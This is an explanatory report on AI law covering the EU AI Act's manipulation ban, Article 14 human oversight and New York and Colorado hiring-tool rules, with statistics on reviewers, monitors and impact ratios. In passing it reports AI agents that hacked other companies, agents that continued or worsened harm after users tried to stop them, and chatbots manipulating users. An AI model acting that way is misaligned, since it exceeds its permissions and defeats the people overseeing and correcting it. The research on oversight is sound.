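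If a system manipulates people incidentally, or if harm was foreseeable, the authority will ask what the provider did to prevent it, and the answer can decide the case. The ban on manipulation then works partly as a duty to take precautions. An authority can verify that a provider tested its chatbot, warned users and trained it to refuse certain requests, even when it cannot verify whether the chatbot still manipulates some users.

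### Complaints and enforcement after harm

The AI Office and national authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2026. The AI Office's responsibilities include systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

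Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the official list of national contact points had only eight entries for 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, and the AI Office has opened online channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Complaints are a weak way to find manipulation, though, because manipulation works best on people who do not notice it. The teacher may think she made a bad investment. Employees are more likely to know if their company tuned its chatbot to exploit hesitant customers, so the whistleblower channel may be more useful.

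Press reports are another source of evidence. The European Commission's first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), used a database of 3,791 AI incidents worldwide between January 2024 and May 2025. The incident summaries were often too short for reliable classification, so the report avoids exact proportions. It concludes that the most harmful therapy chatbots may already fall under Article 5, and that the Commission should monitor AI companions closely.

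No authority appears to have announced a fine or order under the manipulation ban by early December 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. In October, Euronews reported on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The investigation concerns AI agents that hacked other companies (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026), not manipulation.

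In 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a man had taken his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that, on one reading of the law, this case would breach the ban. The harm was clearly serious, and an authority could read the conversations, but it would still have to judge whether the chatbot's replies were a plausible cause of the man's decision. The guidelines exclude harm that results from circumstances in a person's life that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

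### Should the law judge systems by their effects?

The argument for a ban based on effects is that a victim loses the same money whether the company planned the manipulation or the chatbot learned it without anyone noticing. A ban that required proof of a plan would reward companies for not checking whether their systems manipulate people, and a ban on listed techniques would miss new ones.

Developers can reply that they cannot predict whether they are breaking the law. A chatbot's effect depends on who uses it, and the same software could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported in 2025 that undefined terms and open wording were making operators uncertain. Lawyers can misread the guidelines too. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) took them to require an intention to cause significant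 harm, although they state that none is necessary. Because fines can reach 7% of turnover, a cautious company might drop useful features, such as a chatbot feature that presses users to stop smoking.

The European Commission has answered part of this objection. Its guidelines call for a narrow reading of the bans because the fines are so high. They treat the smoking chatbot as lawful even if it uses subliminal techniques, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. They also direct authorities to consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm, so a developer has little reason to fear a fine for an effect that nobody could have expected.

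It is less clear how hard a developer must look for the effects it could have expected. A company that tests its investment chatbot on 400 people will probably miss a shift of two percentage points, while a test on 20,000 will probably find it. The larger test costs more and could create evidence against the company. The Commission could remove some of this uncertainty by specifying how many people a developer should test, for how long and from which groups. It would also have to decide how large a shift is acceptable, and whether that limit should be the same for a risky fund as for a music subscription.

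## Effective human oversight (EU AI Act, Article 14)

The Act relies on people to catch the mistakes a high-risk system still makes after its provider has checked the data, measured the accuracy and tested the defences. Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" during use. A provider cannot confirm this by testing the software alone, because effective oversight also depends on people.

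### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
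- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five. Overriding and stopping are partly functions of the software, so an inspector can try them out. Understanding, awareness and interpretation depend on the person overseeing the system, and trying out the software doesn't test them. The manual for a job-application program may warn that it is unreliable for people who have changed careers, but a recruiter may have forgotten the warning by her three-hundredth application.

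Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but otherwise leaves them free to organise their staff.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. All of these affect the bias, but only Article 14, which sets out the provider's duties, mentions it. A provider might test its program on 30 rested recruiters and find that they catch most errors. If a customer then gives one recruiter 400 applications a day, the provider's test is weak evidence of how many errors she will catch.

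Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not fulfil its duty merely by printing a warning about automation bias in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not make it effective.

### Do people catch the errors?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes from earlier research that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Marino cites it, among other works, on people's weaknesses as overseers.

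The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested oversight of hiring and lending in an experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. They then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

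About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias about nationality. Everyone who used the generic AI received a warning, so the experiment can't show how much the warning helped, but it was clearly not enough to prevent discrimination.

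Yet the professionals did not follow either AI blindly. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants differed by two points, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, roughly the opposite of automation bias. People can seemingly disregard an AI's advice often and still be influenced by its biases. The stakes were only a few euros, though, and recruiters may take more care in real hiring.

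An experiment at the University of Washington found closer agreement with biased advice, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials. This may explain part of the difference from the European result, because a recruiter has little reason to reject the AI's recommendation when candidates are equally good.

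*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study from medicine, where right answers are clearer. Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. This figure does not show whether they made more or fewer errors with the AI than without it.

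### When review adds errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 applications and gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision, and overturn half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

0.50 × 200 = 100 errors removed

0.05 × 9,800 = 490 errors added

The review increased the number of errors from 200 to 590. It overturned only one right decision in twenty, but there were 49 times as many right decisions as wrong ones, so it introduced 490 errors while correcting 100.

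To find the rates at which review is worthwhile, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn, and f the share of right outputs that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors if

c × e > f × (1 − e), or c/f > (1 − e)/e

When e is 2%, the right-hand side is 49, so reviewers must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. Those in the example are only 10 times as likely. If they still catch half of the errors, they must overturn less than about 1% of the right outputs for review to reduce errors overall. If the system were wrong in 20% of cases, the ratio would only need to exceed 4, and the same reviewers would remove 1,000 errors and add 400. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as the system improves.

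This count treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors reviewers remove are more than 4.9 times as serious as those they add, even the review in the example does more good than harm. A bank might decide that wrongly refusing a loan is that much worse than wrongly granting one, and have people review only the refusals.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, does not reveal any of this. Here are three teams that each overturn 200 of the 10,000 decisions:

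| Team | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 200 | 400 |

All three have an override rate of 2%, but team A has removed every error, team B has left the number of errors unchanged, and team C has doubled it. A deployer that knows the system makes 200 errors can tell that a team with more than 400 overrides is doing harm, because at most 200 of them can be corrections. To learn anything more, the deployer has to find out which overrides were right, which is usually impossible for rejected job applicants.

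### Whether explanations help

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" an AI system's output. At a minimum, a loan officer who sees a score of 70 must know whether it means a 70% chance of repayment or a better score than 70% of applicants. A short quiz can check this. On a stricter reading, she must also understand why the system gave this applicant a 70. Marino noted around the time of the Act's adoption that researchers had not agreed how to define or evaluate explainability, and that the leading tools did not yet work for large language models.

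In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every recommendation was explained with plus and minus signs that showed how each characteristic had affected the applicant's grade. Participants who used the generic AI could see that it lowered women's grades for being women, but they followed its recommendations as often as other participants followed the fair AI's. The experiment had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the signs helped a little.

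In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, the running account that an AI agent displays of its plan and actions. The agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on the web by itself. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for errands such as ordering a pizza or comparing aquarium ticket prices. In 16 of the 31 completed attempts, the person and the agent together reached a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

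The researchers then compared three kinds of summary with another 12 people. Participants found the most errors with a summary that listed the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent had approached the task reasonably. A final study, also with 12 people, tested a new display that stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

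An explanation seems most useful when it gives the overseer something to check independently, such as a link to the page where an AI agent found a price. A plausible account of how the agent reached its answer may only make the overseer trust it more.

### Agents that outpace their overseers

Paul and Nandy describe an advisory agent that retrieves information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds. At two seconds per case, it would handle 14,400 cases in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each could check 96, so the deployer would need 150 reviewers to keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before any visible failure.

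*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely watched their agents at work and relied mainly on reviewing the finished product. This is sensible for small tasks if the review is good.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well human oversight works. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent wrote code with a hidden defect that still passed the automatic checks. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second.

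Participants rated their confidence in 43 of the tasks where they failed to fix the defect, and in 34 of those they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's assurance that she has checked the work is therefore weak evidence. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that deployers should look for people who know the subject rather than the tool.

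An agent can also pause and ask permission before each risky step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how constant requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding assistant approve 97% of these requests. Like an override rate, this figure is weak evidence by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

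In a test by Anthropic, reported by the software site Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for the classifier, but the gap is very large. A deployer of a high-risk system could not simply replace its reviewers with such a classifier, since Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons.

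People can approve an agent's actions less often without reducing oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users more often let agents proceed without asking, but also interrupt them more often. Paul and Nandy propose allocating human attention by risk. The agent would wait for approval before irreversible actions, queue moderately risky ones for later review, and do the rest alone while people check a random sample. Sampling can show how often the agent errs, but it doesn't help a customer whose case wasn't checked.

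### What inspectors can check instead

Bauer observes that a regulator can see whether a company has assigned and trained someone to oversee an AI system, but not whether that person is capable of doing so. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart, which is even weaker evidence, and assume that this is enough.

A stop button is easy to check, but a stop command may be less reliable for a program that converses or acts through other software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents and found 42 in which attempts to stop the agent, override it or hand over to a person failed to restore human control. In 25 of these, the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected. In another 60 incidents, nobody intervened in time, so a working stop button would not have helped.

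Training records show that an overseer attended a course. End-of-course test results are better evidence of what the overseer knew, at least at the time.

Override logs are more informative if they include times. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps for signs of inattention. Dissanayake and colleagues found some support for this, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. But a reviewer who knows her employer is timing her can leave a case open without working on it. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the logs may be gone by the time a rejected applicant goes to court.

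Under the Act, deployers of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera with a list of suspects, may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But two people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake, so the true figure would be between 4% and 20%. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are among the most likely users, but the rule does not apply to them where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

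Inspecting staffing is more promising. One of Paul and Nandy's checks compares the number of cases waiting for review with the reviewers' capacity. Enough time doesn't guarantee good oversight, but if a company allows 20 seconds for a decision that needs five minutes, an inspector can conclude without testing anybody that the oversight is not effective.

According to Portail Qualité, a European standard on human oversight (prEN 18229-3) and international guidance (ISO/IEC 42105) were both still under development in July 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always justify its approach afterwards as the best possible. Laux and Ruschemeier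 want the standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. This would keep the standard up to date, but providers would have to interpret unsettled research.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

Green proposed requiring public bodies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. One way to get this evidence is to insert known errors into the overseers' normal work and count how many they catch. Airports test security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Langer and colleagues describe similar studies, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect problems and correctly override bad decisions.

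A tester could mix 100 wrong outputs and 300 right ones into the queue of the reviewers from the earlier example. If the reviewers overturned 50 of the wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 40% to 60%. If they overturned none of the right ones, the rule of three would put their rate of wrongly overturning outputs below 1%, roughly the level below which review does more good than harm. If they overturned 15 of the right ones, the deployer would have good evidence that the review does more harm than good.

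The test's value depends on which errors are planted. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. A company that wanted a good score could plant errors that are easy to catch. Errors of fact, such as a wrong birth year, are also much easier to plant than wrong judgements, because a tester cannot plant an unfair rejection unless people agree on what would have been fair.

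Planted errors can also make overseers more alert than usual. If one output in four is wrong, compared with 2% in real work, a reviewer will soon learn to expect errors. At the 2% rate, 100 planted errors would require 5,000 cases, or more than 400 hours of work at five minutes each. Alertness can also fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

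Langer and colleagues leave open how often a company should repeat such a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff, and note that running one takes substantial expertise in empirical methods. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard" but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will demand anything so expensive. A reasonable compromise would be to require testing where an undetected error can damage someone's health or deprive them of their liberty. The tester would also have to remove each planted error before it affected a real person.

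### Who takes the blame

Green also objects that oversight policies give a false sense of security and help vendors and public bodies escape responsibility for harm. Suppose a bank gives one employee 400 loan decisions a day to review, and she confirms a wrong refusal. The log contains her name and the time. She had the authority to override the system, so the bank can present the error as hers, even though its managers chose the workload and the software company designed the screen.

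She would find it hard to defend herself by blaming automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely proves a psychological bias, which usually takes many observations to establish. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions. If the bank has to keep staffing records, those experts can use them to show that nobody could have done the job properly.

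The main reply to Green is that without a reviewer, nobody would hear objections. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. A nominal reviewer does not necessarily satisfy Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final loan decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with Article 14 and still make what the GDPR counts as automated decisions.

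They also suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error as long as people keep the power to decide. That would justify keeping reviewers who make the results slightly worse. But under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reviewers who increase the number of errors from 200 to 590 do not serve that aim.

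Review of contested decisions is easier to defend on both grounds. People who object to a decision are probably more likely than others to have a good case. If 20% of contested decisions are wrong, the reviewers from the example would correct 10 out of every 100 and wrongly overturn 4. Article 26 helps by requiring deployers to inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists in decisions about them. The bank employee would also have far fewer than 400 cases a day, and applicants could tell her what the system had missed.

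## Non-discriminatory hiring tools (New York City Local Law 144 and Colorado)

A rejected applicant may be able to point out a mistake in her own case, but she can rarely show that the software disadvantages women, because that requires comparing its results for many men and many women. New York City requires such comparisons for some hiring tools. Colorado passed a law requiring precautions against discrimination instead, but repealed it before it took effect.

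Removing sex and race from the data doesn't guarantee that a program treats groups equally. A program that isn't given an applicant's sex can still lower her score for a gap in employment, which is more common among mothers. An inspector therefore has to look at the program's results and decide which ones to compare.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

In this example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 400 people (40%) are suitable for the job, and in group B, 200 (20%) are. Statisticians call these percentages base rates. A program gives every applicant a score and selects those above a cut-off. The table shows its results for group A and for three possible cut-offs in group B.

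| | Group A | Group B, middle cut-off | Group B, high cut-off | Group B, low cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people selected | 280 | 140 | 70 | 160 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 120 | 160 | 30 | 240 |
| Share of suitable people selected | 70% | 70% | 35% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable people selected | 20% | 20% | 4% | 30% |
| Precision (share of those selected who are suitable) | 70% | 47% | 70% | 40% |
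| Selection rate | 40% | 30% | 10% | 40% |

With the middle cut-off, the program makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but it selects fewer people from group B, and those it selects are less often suitable. The high cut-off makes precision equal, but a suitable person in group B is then half as likely to be selected as a suitable person in group A. The low cut-off makes the selection rates equal, but precision and both error rates differ.

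A more accurate program would still face this conflict unless it made no errors at all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short equation. Let p be the base rate, PPV the precision, FNR the share of suitable people the program rejects and FPR the share of unsuitable people it selects. Out of N applicants, the program selects pN × (1 − FNR) suitable ones. For each of these, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. Dividing the number of unsuitable people selected by the number of unsuitable applicants, (1 − p)N, gives

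FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. For example, with a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% for both groups, the false positive rate is 20% for group A, where the base rate is 40%, and 7.5% for group B, where the base rate is 20%.

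Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were true. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended, equal reliability made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

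Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions. In each group, about 70% of people with a score of 70% should turn out to be suitable. The average score of suitable people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unsuitable people. All three conditions can hold exactly only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and approximately only if one of these is nearly true. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so human recruiters face the same conflict.

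In hiring, the base rates are uncertain because they rest on recruiters' past judgements. If those recruiters undervalued people in group B, the true base rate might be 40% in both groups. The conflict would then disappear, along with any excuse for selecting fewer people from group B.

### Discrimination also depends on reasons

American employment law permits some statistical differences between groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which is treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. It also forbids some practices with a disparate impact, which appear neutral but disadvantage one group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with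 less disparate impact.

Suppose two delivery companies use the same program, which favours applicants who can lift 30 kilograms and therefore selects fewer women. Drivers at the first company carry washing machines up the stairs, while drivers at the second deliver letters. The statistics could be identical, but probably only the first company could justify using the program. An inspector therefore has to examine the job as well as the software.

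Title VII also forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. If groups A and B were men and women, an employer could not pick a different cut-off for group B from the table. It would have to change what the program measures, or apply one cut-off to everybody and accept the results.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish a statistic but does not require them to prove that their tools are fair. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the law's three main duties for employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the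 tool.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains, this is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

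For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

US employment guidelines have long included a four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests a possible disparate impact that deserves investigation. This is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule or set any other pass mark. An employer must publish its ratio whether it is 0.3 or 1.0, and publishing it satisfies that duty.

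The impact ratio is purely a proxy metric, with the advantage that anyone who has the data can check the arithmetic. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that automates the law's tests, but it lists data reliability among the problems encountered. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

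### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure errors. In the table above, the middle cut-off gives group B a ratio of 0.75 even though the error rates are equal for both groups. The low cut-off gives a ratio of 1.00, although the program then selects 30% of the unsuitable people in group B and only 20% of those in group A.

It also does not show whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for all large groups, so its published audit would look excellent even though its selections had nothing to do with who could do the work.

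The calculation leaves out people who never applied. If an employer shows its advertisement mostly to men, it might receive applications from 1,000 men and 100 women. A tool that selected 40% of each group would have a ratio of 1.00, and the employer would invite 400 men and 40 women to interviews.

The ratio can also make a large difference in rejections look small. If a first screening passes 98% of men and 94% of women, the women's ratio is 0.96, but the tool rejects women at three times the rate of men.

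The ratio's reliability also depends on sample size. If a tool selects 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, the ratio is 0.75, but in samples this small a gap of that size often arises by chance. If it selects 2,000 of 5,000 men and 1,650 of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.825, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A confidence interval for each ratio would show how precise it is.

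Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data for the audit if each contributes its own. Suppose ten employers each have the same number of applicants, half of them women. Nine select 40% of both sexes, while the tenth selects 40% of men and 20% of women. The pooled selection rates are 38% for women and 40% for men, so the tenth employer can publish a ratio of 0.95 even though its own is 0.50.

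Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of how employers responded to the law, found that audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. The law also does not require audits to cover age or disability. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, settled its first case about algorithmic bias in hiring. The system in that case automatically rejected all older applicants. An audit limited to sex and race is not designed to find this kind of bias.

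### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Eleven employers had posted both.

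The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, while others may have sent notices by e-mail or not yet found an auditor. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

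Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. To find out, an inspector would have to learn how much weight recruiters give to the score in practice. The researchers suggest defining covered tools by what they do, so that any program that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

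Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with two low ratios and removed it before the study began, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

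Employers with poor results have a good reason not to publish them. The city can fine them between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could serve as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Selective publication therefore explains the good results more plausibly than a market full of fair tools, although the interviews are only indirect evidence. The sample also included only the kinds of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the study took place within months of the law's start.

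Even an applicant who finds an audit may not be able to tell whether the tool treats her group better or worse than human recruiters do. The audit might give her group an impact ratio of 0.85, but employers do not have to publish the ratio for their human recruiters, which could be lower.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and it relied on complaints to do so. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

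The department examined the bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. These figures concern compliance with the rules on audits and publication. They don't show how many of the tools discriminate, because no impact ratio is itself a violation under Local Law 144.

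The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had since gained a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. These changes should help inspectors find more missing audits, but inspectors will still have no set ratio at which to intervene.

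Federal pressure on employers is weakening. The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC plans to rescind. National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the rescission would not bind other agencies. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission* explains that the agency has also shifted enforcement away from disparate impact.

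Rescinding guidelines doesn't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact. But New York's law relies on others to act on the numbers employers publish, and the federal agency best placed to act is losing interest in doing so. If employers feared federal action less, they might be more willing to publish low ratios, but they would also have less reason to improve them.

### Colorado's duty of care

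Colorado took a different approach in its AI Act of May 2024. Companies that developed or used high-risk AI for decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other important matters would have had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company completed listed steps, such as a risk-management programme and impact assessments, a court would have applied a rebuttable presumption, assuming that the company had used reasonable care unless the state's attorney general showed otherwise.

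Reasonable care is easier to assess than the absence of discrimination, because courts have long judged whether people took sensible precautions. Suppose a retailer in Denver completed every step but its hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. The attorney general could have tried to show that the retailer saw this figure and ignored it. If the retailer had investigated the figure and found no better tool, it might have met its duty even though women continued to get fewer interviews.

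Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect, so this approach was never tested. The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026, the law then faced a federal lawsuit, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original Act, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive".

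Colorado's new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The remaining requirements are mainly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

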